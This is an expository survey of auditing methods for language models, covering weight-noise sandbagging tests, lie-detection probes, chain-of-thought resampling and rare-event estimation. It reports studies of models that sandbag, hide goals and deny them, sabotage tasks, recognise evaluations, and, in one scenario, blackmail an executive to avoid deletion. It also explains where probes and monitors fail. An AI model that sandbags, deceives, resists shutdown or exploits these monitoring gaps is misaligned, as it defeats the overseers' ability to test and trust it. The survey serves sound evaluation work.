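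The same example shows why an auditor should not lower the temperature to get steadier scores. Greedy decoding could turn every question into a certain success or a certain failure. The whole 1/4 would then come from differences between questions, and resampling could not reduce it. Repeated runs on those questions would give the same score, but that score would be no more reliable for predicting performance on new questions. It could also be wrong on average, as the greedy score for DeepSWE-preview would be if the agent ran at T = 1.

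### Weight noise as a test for sandbagging

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous ability in order to avoid regulation, or a model might do badly because it has learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Governments and AI companies use tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model with a falsely low score could be released with too few.

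Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed weight noise as a way to detect it. They reasoned that a sandbagging model needs both the ability and some mechanism that suppresses it. Random damage may sometimes break the mechanism first, in which case the damaged model will score higher than the original. The method has four steps:

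1. Score the unaltered model on the test.
2. Add a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each weight, and score the model again.
3. Repeat this for 100 values of σ up to 0.01, with five sets of random numbers.
4. Divide the best noisy score by the original score to get the *improvement ratio*.

In most of the experiments, the model was prompted to answer incorrectly. Two other models were *password-locked*, meaning they had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Improvement ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models without sandbagging. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models outside its training data.

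The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. After reading a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic, it solved only 66.6% of 30 math problems. Two versions with noisy weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning did not mention the note. Tice and colleagues concluded that such increases in accuracy were distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without comparing the model to a normal one.

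Some of the high ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly can score well below chance. If it gets 5% on questions with four options, noise that destroyed all its knowledge and left it guessing would raise the score to 25%, a ratio of 5. The highest ratio in the study, 10.3, is possible only if the original score was below 10%. An auditor should therefore check that the noisy score is well above chance, as it was for Mistral Large.

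The ratio also depends on how much room there is to improve. A normal model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while a sandbagging model that scores 30% could reach 3.3. Part of the difference in ratios between the two groups may reflect their starting scores.

### Models built to fool the auditors

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried the method on harder cases in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of them to sandbag, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers but could not do so reliably. Once the answers were known, the researchers tested weight noise on the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Both were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Cedar had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model.

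The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, so adding noise did provide some evidence of sandbagging. But the gap of 0.056 was smaller than the typical spread within either group (0.116 and 0.076), so judging from a single ratio would often give the wrong answer. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

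Cedar and Oak also underperformed by less than many models in the earlier study. On a set of reasoning problems, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it, so even full recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.2. Sandbagging this mild could still hide an important ability while leaving little for the noise test to detect.

A second problem is that models often score below their ability without deliberately underperforming, which Taylor and colleagues call *under-elicitation*. The prompt may be unclear, for example, or further training may have weakened a skill. Cedar and Oak often improved under noise even when the prompt contained the password and they were not expected to underperform deliberately. The improvement ratio was strongly correlated (r = 0.74) with how far a model's score had fallen below that of the original Llama model. The relationship was similar with and without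 the password, so the noise seems to detect underperformance whatever its cause.

Training recovered hidden abilities more reliably. After the researchers trained each model on one correct solution to a hacking task, Cedar's score rose from 31% to 59% and Oak's from 28% to 64%. But a model that wasn't sandbagging improved from 28% to 98% at tic-tac-toe after the same treatment. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, even though an improvement does not show whether the model had been sandbagging.

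### What a higher score under noise means

If a noisy model does well on problems whose answers it could not have guessed, that is good evidence that the original network contained most of what was needed. Small random changes are very unlikely to create the ability to solve math problems. For a safety test, this evidence may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, because someone with access to the weights could recover the ability in the same way.

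The auditor first has to rule out luck, because the method picks the best of hundreds of scores. Suppose noise has no real effect on a model that scores 60%, and chance moves each measured score by about 3 percentage points. The best of 20 noisy scores will then average nearly 66%, or 1.09 times the original score, which is as high as the average ratio for Cedar and Oak when they were sandbagging. The auditor can check for this by testing the best noisy network on new questions, where an improvement due to luck should mostly disappear.

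Even a real improvement does not show that the deployed model will ever use the ability. The score was measured on the noisy network, so it does not show how often, or under what conditions, the unaltered network would use the ability. It also does not establish a motive. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden ability, because the noise may have damaged the ability before it affected whatever was suppressing it. Tice and colleagues expected this problem to be worse on harder tasks, which may depend on more fragile skills.

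Noise may also affect a model because the model can detect it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to the internal activations of eight open models while they processed a sentence, then asked each model whether anything had disturbed it. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest noise, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. The experiment did not add noise to the weights or test whether the models behaved differently as a result. But it raises the possibility that a model could treat noise as a sign of a test, which would add to the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being evaluated.

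The best follow-up is to look for the same ability in the unaltered model. An auditor can try different prompts, or write the first words of the reply and let the model continue. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested the second technique on models trained to hide a fact, and it was among the most effective methods in all three experiments. This technique leaves the weights unchanged, so a correct answer comes from the deployed network, though in a context that users may never create. If the model also succeeds with an ordinary prompt at the deployed settings, the auditor has direct evidence about deployment and no longer needs the noisy result.

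## Reading a language model's internals on text it did or did not write

A language model's state is its text, so an auditor can observe the model in states that deployment seldom reaches without changing its weights. Many studies of a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for each token, use text that another model wrote or that the model itself wrote because a prompt told it to. Findings from such text sometimes hold for the model's ordinary output and sometimes fail badly.

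### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a text has some property, such as being a lie. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained theirs in three steps:

1. Collect prompts that each come with a truthful reply and a deceptive one.
2. Run the model over each prompt and reply, and record the activations in its middle layer at the last token of the reply.
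3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups.

The probe then gives each new reply a score of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The auditor treats a reply as a suspected lie if its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful reply. It is 0.5 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if the threshold is wrong.

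In the second step the model only reads the reply, so the calculation is the same whoever wrote it. This is convenient because models seldom lie spontaneously in tests. But text is *on-policy* only if the deployed model sampled it, and *off-policy* text can be extremely unlikely to occur in deployment. Suppose a model typically gives each token of its own replies a probability of 50%, and each token of another model's replies 25%. It is then about 10¹⁵ times less likely to produce a particular 50-token reply by the other model than a typical 50-token reply of its own.

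Some models can also recognize text they did not write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, distinguishing original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. When the task was only to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 ever mentioned the replacement. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat-trained models recognize and react to their own generations.

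If a model can recognize text it did not write, its activations must carry some information about who wrote the text, and a probe can detect that information. If all the lies in the probe's training data come from another model and all the truthful replies come from the model under study, the probe may learn to detect authorship instead of lying.

### Lies on request and spontaneous lies

Text that a model wrote can still be unlike its deployed output if a prompt told it to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test set contained 2,979 lies by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, of which only 271 were spontaneous, and 2,928 by one with 70 billion, of which only 122 were. When the spontaneous lies were pooled with the rest, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger.

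Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same prompt. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful replies in 90% to 100% of pairs. Detectors trained on text by people and other models scored spontaneous lies higher in only 54% of pairs for the smaller model and 53% for the larger, close to chance. Training on the model's own text raised these figures to 61% and 72%. That text was mostly written on instruction, which may be why it did not help more. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's.

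Many of the missed lies were subtle, misleading by omission or euphemism. One disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect doubtful labels. But an auditor relying on the overall AUROC of 0.98 would still have badly misjudged how well the detector handles spontaneous lies.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better transfer in a similar Llama model. The prompts stated a fact and then either told the model to deceive or gave it an incentive to. The table gives the best AUROC for each combination.

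| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed lies did worse when it also had to identify the type of lie. It correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with more than 99% of honest replies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained to detect them easily detects the more obvious ones too.

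The two studies' results may differ partly because Luikham compared lies with truthful replies to other prompts. A probe can then score well by recognizing scenarios in which the model tends to lie. Comparing replies to the same prompt rules this out. Luikham also filtered the examples, which may have removed the most ambiguous ones. Both studies suggest that instructed lies are easier to detect than spontaneous ones, and that an auditor should not use them to estimate how many spontaneous lies a probe will catch.

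### Changing the author or the subject

A mismatch between training and test text can also cause false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied detectors trained on other authors' text to the 8-billion-parameter model's own replies, the thresholds that caught nearly all lies also flagged more than half of the truthful replies. The reverse mismatch caused almost as many false alarms in the 70-billion-parameter model. A model's own text is therefore better training data for an auditor only because it matches what the detector will read in deployment.

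A change of subject can have the same effect. Detectors trained on a different set of questions flagged more than 30% of truthful replies in Qwen models at a threshold that caught 90% of lies. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the rate was below 3% for all models with more than a billion parameters. The change had less effect on results for Llama models.

The source of the text also matters much more for some behaviors than for others, according to work by Kirch and colleagues cited in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). By Checkervarty's account, the way researchers generate the training text matters most for behaviors defined by the intent behind a reply rather than by its wording, such as deception and sandbagging. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing a gap between subject domains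 may take much more varied training data.

Checkervarty measured this kind of gap for three other properties, using Gemma 3 27B. Each probe was trained on one kind of conversation, such as medical dialogues, and then tested on other kinds. The table gives the median AUROC, first for conversations that four other models generated and then for those from existing datasets.

| Property the probe detects | Generated conversations | Existing datasets |
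|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Replies can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without justification or embellishing a summary, and a probe trained on one kind of failure often misses the others. Within a single kind of conversation, all three properties were about equally easy to learn, and 7 to 11 generated examples typically gave half of the possible improvement. An auditor with limited resources should therefore first check how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on the others. If it works poorly, a few examples of every kind will help more than many examples of one.

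*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes a related point about eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data. Some were called deception probes but had in effect been trained to detect false statements. This difference matters when a model plays a role, because its statements, like an actor's lines, can be false without deceiving anyone.

### When the text gives the answer away

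A probe can also succeed by detecting evidence that anyone could read in the transcript. If a system prompt tells the model to fail a test, for example, the activations will reflect that instruction, and the probe may respond to it whether or not the model underperforms. Researchers who test text-only monitors routinely remove such evidence first.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) applied the same filter to probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behavior lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

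Filtering tokens from the probe's input does not remove all their influence, because the model has already used them to compute the activations of later tokens. So the study also trained models to show a behavior without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89.

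A probe that relies on textual evidence may still be useful, since it takes far less compute than having a second language model read every transcript. But it does not provide the independent check on a model's internal state that auditors often want. A deployed model that sandbags would probably do so without an instruction in the prompt, so a probe's high scores on instructed sandbagging are weak evidence that it would detect sandbagging in deployment.

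### Agents caught in sabotage

The best evidence that probes can transfer comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They assembled 163,016 labeled conversations of 28 types, nearly all off-policy for the models they studied. They then tested the probes on text that AI agents wrote while carrying out long computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden task that the user had not asked for.

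After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question about whether it had done anything outside the user's request. They filled in the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score, then changed the answer to "Yes" and took the difference between the two scores. On one set of tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions. On another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

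The inserted question probably helps explain why the probe transferred well. Most of the training conversations ended with a similar question and a written-in answer, so the probe read nearly the same kind of final exchange in training and in the test. The auditor perturbs the conversation in the same way each time to put the model in a state similar to those the probe was trained on. If the auditor does this on a copy of the conversation, the agent's own actions don't change.

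Textual evidence can explain only part of the result. The hidden instruction was in the agents' context, but it was also there during the steps before an agent began its hidden task, which the researchers counted as innocent. Another test is harder to explain by text alone. Eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have, removed the reasoning, and used the probe to separate false denials from true ones. The wording of a denial does not reveal which goal the model has. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

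The researchers kept only the clearest cases in this test, and a much simpler method did as well as the probe. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked if it had been truthful produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The labels are also uncertain because models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs that researchers attribute to them, a concern noted in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). This may explain the AUROC of 0.63 for the model with a hidden goal of underperforming at math, which rose to 0.93 after the researchers put an example of the behavior into the conversation.

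Several differences could explain why these probes succeeded where earlier detectors failed on spontaneous lies. The training set was larger and more varied, and performance was still improving when the researchers had used all of it. The best probes read many tokens and layers at once. Model size may also matter, since every type of probe did much worse on the smallest models. The studies also had different targets. Hollinsworth and colleagues defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and excluded misleading statements that are true. Many of the spontaneous lies that the earlier detectors missed were omissions, so these results don't show that the newer probes would catch them.

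False alarms would remain a problem in long tasks even for a good probe. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and the errors are independent, an honest agent has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 100 steps.

### Sampling the reasoning again

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. One chain is a single sample, which isn't enough to show that the reasons stated in it caused the decision. If a model writes that it wants to survive and then blackmails someone, an auditor can't tell from that chain whether the model would have done the same without writing that sentence.

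Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, answer such questions by letting the model continue many times from a chosen point. They studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains that led to blackmail, and then tested each sentence as follows:

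1. Cut the chain just before the sentence.
2. Let the model write the rest 100 times, at the same sampling settings.
3. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, as measured by a program that compares sentences.
4. Compare how these continuations end with what happens when the original sentence stays in place.

They measured the difference between the two sets of outcomes with the *KL divergence*,

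Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)],

where p(x) is the share of continuations with outcome x when the sentence is gone, and q(x) is the share when it stays. The result is zero if removing the sentence changes nothing. If removal lowers the blackmail rate from 60% to 50%, and there are only two outcomes, it is about 0.02.

This first measure gave similar values for every type of sentence, partly because a model can drop an idea in one place and write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore introduced *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing. After each resampling, they looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two were similar enough, they cut the chain at the new sentence and resampled from there. They then recalculated each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never reappeared.

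Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival matters more than ethics, had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes near 50%, that is a change of roughly two to four percentage points. Adding self-preservation sentences to the chains also made little difference. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one about threatening to expose the affair, had larger effects.

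Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements look more like rationalizations than causes. This is reasonable as a claim about the sentences, but the threat of deletion may still have influenced the model. The emails about it stayed in the prompt in every continuation, and the model could have responded to them without writing about survival. An auditor could test this by removing the threat from the emails. The larger effect of planning sentences is also less informative than it seems, because a chain of thought that never mentions a plan to blackmail is naturally less likely to end in blackmail.

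### Sentences the model would write itself

Researchers also test the role of reasoning by inserting their own sentences into a model's chain of thought. Macar and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps the text on-policy. To insert a doubt, for example, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose those that expressed doubt. They compared these with doubts written by hand, by other models, and by the same model in a different chain.

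The sampled sentences changed the model's decisions much more. Some eliminated blackmail, while the other three types mostly had effects near zero. The table shows how often an insertion had no visible effect on the next few lines of reasoning, and how often it changed the plan. The last two columns come from a separate test on math problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Math: no effect | Math: new plan |
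|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored the sampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. In math, the order partly reversed, and handwritten sentences had the most visible effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Off-policy text can therefore either hide or exaggerate an effect.

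A handwritten sentence can still support a conditional claim, but the deployed model might almost never write that sentence at that point. Macar and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, so the model could not have written a sentence with even one token outside the top 95% of probability mass.

Resampling can also reveal influences that the chain never mentions. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions after a hint that favored a wrong option. The researchers took chains that followed the hint without mentioning it, and moved longer and longer portions into a prompt without the hint. The model's preference for the wrong answer usually grew gradually as the portion got longer. Such a chain may contain no single false sentence for a probe or a human reader to find.

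The method needs 6,000 continuations for a chain of 60 sentences, at 100 per sentence. Even then, a measured rate near 50% is typically off by about five percentage points by chance. Because the method requires so much sampling, an auditor will usually have to limit it to a few important decisions.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Activations from natural text do not automatically explain a model's behavior either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help to predict how a model responds to a changed prompt. Their system, CHIVE, was developed in a fellowship program at Anthropic and works in four steps:

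1. Sample 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a language model search the replies for unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sample new replies, and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
4. Have another model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, parameter names led Gemma 3 27B to misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

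Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if the behavior's frequency had changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had changed by 15 or less. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools. *Activation oracles* are models that answer questions about activations, *natural-language autoencoders* describe activations in words, and *sparse autoencoders* break them down into features with short labels.

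None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after an overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The tools changed the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, which the transcript already showed. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the effective edits. Like saliency maps, the tools could show that something was present in the network without showing what it did.

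These were the models' own replies to mostly real prompts, so off-policy text can't explain the failure. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with an implanted secret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behavior is usually visible in the prompt. Success at finding implanted behaviors is therefore limited evidence that a tool can explain natural ones.

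The test was limited to tools that read activations, since a tool that changed them could have come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviors tested were simple. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. The results do not rule out that the tools help with such questions. But the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, and they point out that most of those reports do not compare the tools with a reading of the transcript.

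### Testing on the model's own output

An auditor who wants to use a probe or a similar tool on a deployed model can reduce these problems with the following procedure:

1. Sample replies at the deployed settings, with the deployed system prompt and tools, and save the complete text. Running the same network over that text later gives the same activations, apart from rounding, as long as the context is identical. If the service deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, the auditor has to delete it too.
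2. Set aside some of these natural replies before choosing a layer, a type of probe or a threshold. Keep all replies to the same prompt on one side of the split.
3. Choose the threshold using other natural, truthful replies, because the false-alarm rate can change greatly with the source of the text.
4. Test the probe separately on each source of text.
5. Give a language model the same transcripts without the activations, and check whether the probe does better. Repeat the comparison after removing any text that reveals the answer.
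6. Test claims about causes by editing the prompt or resampling the reasoning, and not from activations alone.

Suppose a lie detector gives these results:

| Source of the test text | Lies tested | Lies caught | Truthful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 500 | 96% | 2% |
| The deployed model, told to lie | 450 | 90% | 4% |
| The deployed model, no instruction | 50 | 40% | 12% |

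The detector caught 90.5% of all 1,000 lies. But only the 50 lies in the last row resemble deployment, and with so few examples, the true detection rate for such lies could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The auditor should report that range and put any remaining effort into finding more examples of natural lies, since another thousand instructed lies would not narrow the range.

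## Estimating behavior in rare states

Some behaviors are so rare that an auditor can collect few or no natural examples. Finding one example and estimating how often the behavior occurs are then separate tasks. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) calls them failure search and risk estimation, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models.

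An auditor can use any perturbation to search for a failure, as long as the deployed policy can then reproduce it. Estimating the failure's probability is more demanding because the estimate has to include every common way the failure happens, at the right frequency. But estimating is sometimes easier than searching. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

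### What plain sampling can rule out

The simplest method is to run the deployed policy n times and count the failures. If each rollout fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n rollouts without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

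If a million rollouts contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million. A failure with a probability of one in ten million per rollout has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million rollouts, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion deployed rollouts.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more rollouts than seeing one failure. With n rollouts and a small failure probability p per rollout, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a billion, that means about 100 billion rollouts.

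Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing a fall required about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent had trained on. When they compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell in the plain test, so the test could not rank them.

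The limit applies only to the starts or prompts that the auditor sampled from. A million clean replies to one prompt are no evidence about other prompts. The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled 9,000 replies to 90 prompts from each model. It then multiplied each failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict the number of incidents under three definitions of failure. The strictest counted only harmful replies, the next added all other non-refusals, and the broadest also added gibberish.

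### Making a rare action common

Many failures require an unusual choice early on, and an auditor can make that choice more common. Suppose a coding agent turns on administrator access in 1 task out of 10,000 and then deletes a database in 10% of those tasks. The deployed failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 plain rollouts, the auditor would expect 0.1 deletions, and the estimated failure rate would have a relative standard error of 316%.

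Now suppose the auditor makes the agent turn on administrator access half the time and changes nothing else. About 500 of the 10,000 test rollouts end in a deletion. Each has an importance weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00001,

which is the correct rate. The relative standard error is now only 4.4%. Plain sampling would need about 53 million rollouts to be as accurate.

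Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains the improvement. For N test rollouts,

relative variance = (1 − r + D) / (rN),

where r is the share of test rollouts that fail and D is the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. Here r is 0.05 and D is 0, because every deletion has the same weight. The relative variance is 0.95/500 = 0.0019, and its square root is 4.4%.

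The method becomes unreliable if the failure can also happen in a way that the auditor did not make more common. Suppose the agent also deletes the database by mistyping a file path in 2 of every 100,000 tasks where administrator access is off. The true failure rate is now 3 in 100,000. The test policy leaves access off only half the time, so 10,000 test rollouts contain an average of 0.1 such mistakes. About 90% of audits will contain none and give an estimate of roughly 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. Most of the others will contain one, with a weight of 2, and give an estimate of about 21 in 100,000, seven times the true rate. A typical audit therefore underestimates the risk, even though the estimates are correct on average.

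The auditor can't detect this problem from the weights. The true value of D is now about 2,200, but an audit that misses the typing mistake will calculate it as 0. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights among the observed failures don't show that the test has covered the others. Plain rollouts can at least limit the size of the gap. Ten thousand rollouts without a failure would rule out an overlooked cause that occurs in more than about 3 tasks in 10,000, but not one as rare as the typing mistake.

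### Greedy policies and unusual starts

Reweighting random actions can't help if the deployed policy is greedy, because any rollout with a non-greedy action has a weight of zero. If the coding agent is greedy and ranks "leave administrator access off" first, all 500 deletions that followed the forced choice have a weight of zero.

A greedy policy can therefore reach rare states only from unusual starts or through chance in the environment, such as a tool that occasionally times out. An auditor can make either more common in the test. The environment's probabilities then no longer cancel out of the weight, so the weight must include the probability of the start or timeout in deployment divided by its probability in the test.

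Uesato and colleagues reweighted starts in this way. They varied the starting pose of a humanoid trained with a method that produces deterministic policies. For an agent that drove a simulated car, the start was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall. To decide which starts to test, they trained a network to predict the chance of failure from each one. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents, which often had random noise in their actions.

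To search for failures, they drew many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its predicted risk. A start with 100 times the predicted risk of another is oversampled 10 times as much. The table gives the number of episodes needed for each task. They counted estimates as reliable if 95% of them came within a factor of three of the true rate.

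| Task | Driving, plain | Driving, guided | Humanoid, plain | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate reliably | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, guidance made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimation only 34 times faster. Estimation gained less because it has to account for all the failures, not just the easiest one to find.

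The noisy agents only influenced which starts the researchers tested. The finished agent produced every rollout in the estimate, so an inaccurate predictor made the method less efficient but did not bias it, as long as every start that could lead to a failure could be selected. The method still assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of rollouts.

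An auditor could apply the same idea to saved user prompts. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of them as risky. The auditor tests 5,000 flagged prompts and 5,000 others, and finds 50 failures among the flagged prompts and none among the rest. The estimated failure rate is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. But the 5,000 clean results are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.06% among unflagged prompts, which make up 99% of the total. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the unflagged prompts, and testing more flagged ones would not reduce it. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of prompts missing from the saved set.

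Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a greedy language model, which always picks the highest-scoring token, would pick a particular token after a random input. The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and the models had one to four layers. Each method could run a model about 65,000 times, while the true probabilities came from more than four billion random inputs.

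The importance-sampling methods favored input tokens that raised the target token's score. Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, did not need to find any input that produced the target. One version split each of n sampled activations into two parts and recombined the parts in every possible way, giving n² artificial examples. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

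The recombination assumes the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method only ensures they are uncorrelated, so its estimates can be biased. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors of concern usually involve long outputs, not single tokens. They also drew each input token independently, which made the weights easy to calculate but produced text unlike what users write.

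### Altering a language model and correcting for it

When a language model samples its replies, the same prompt can produce a rare failure by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to bypass refusals. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

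| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even rare mistakes by the judge matter when each request gets 10,000 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm. Olmo's 17.9% suggests errors were rarer than that on its replies, but the judge's error rate may differ between models. An auditor should check the flagged replies by hand.

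To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled from this version and used importance weights to correct for the change. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling, though they used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The altered model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensured this by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's. They could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens to keep the weights from varying too much, because each altered token multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the deployed model uses a top-p cutoff, any reply that contains an excluded token has a weight of zero.

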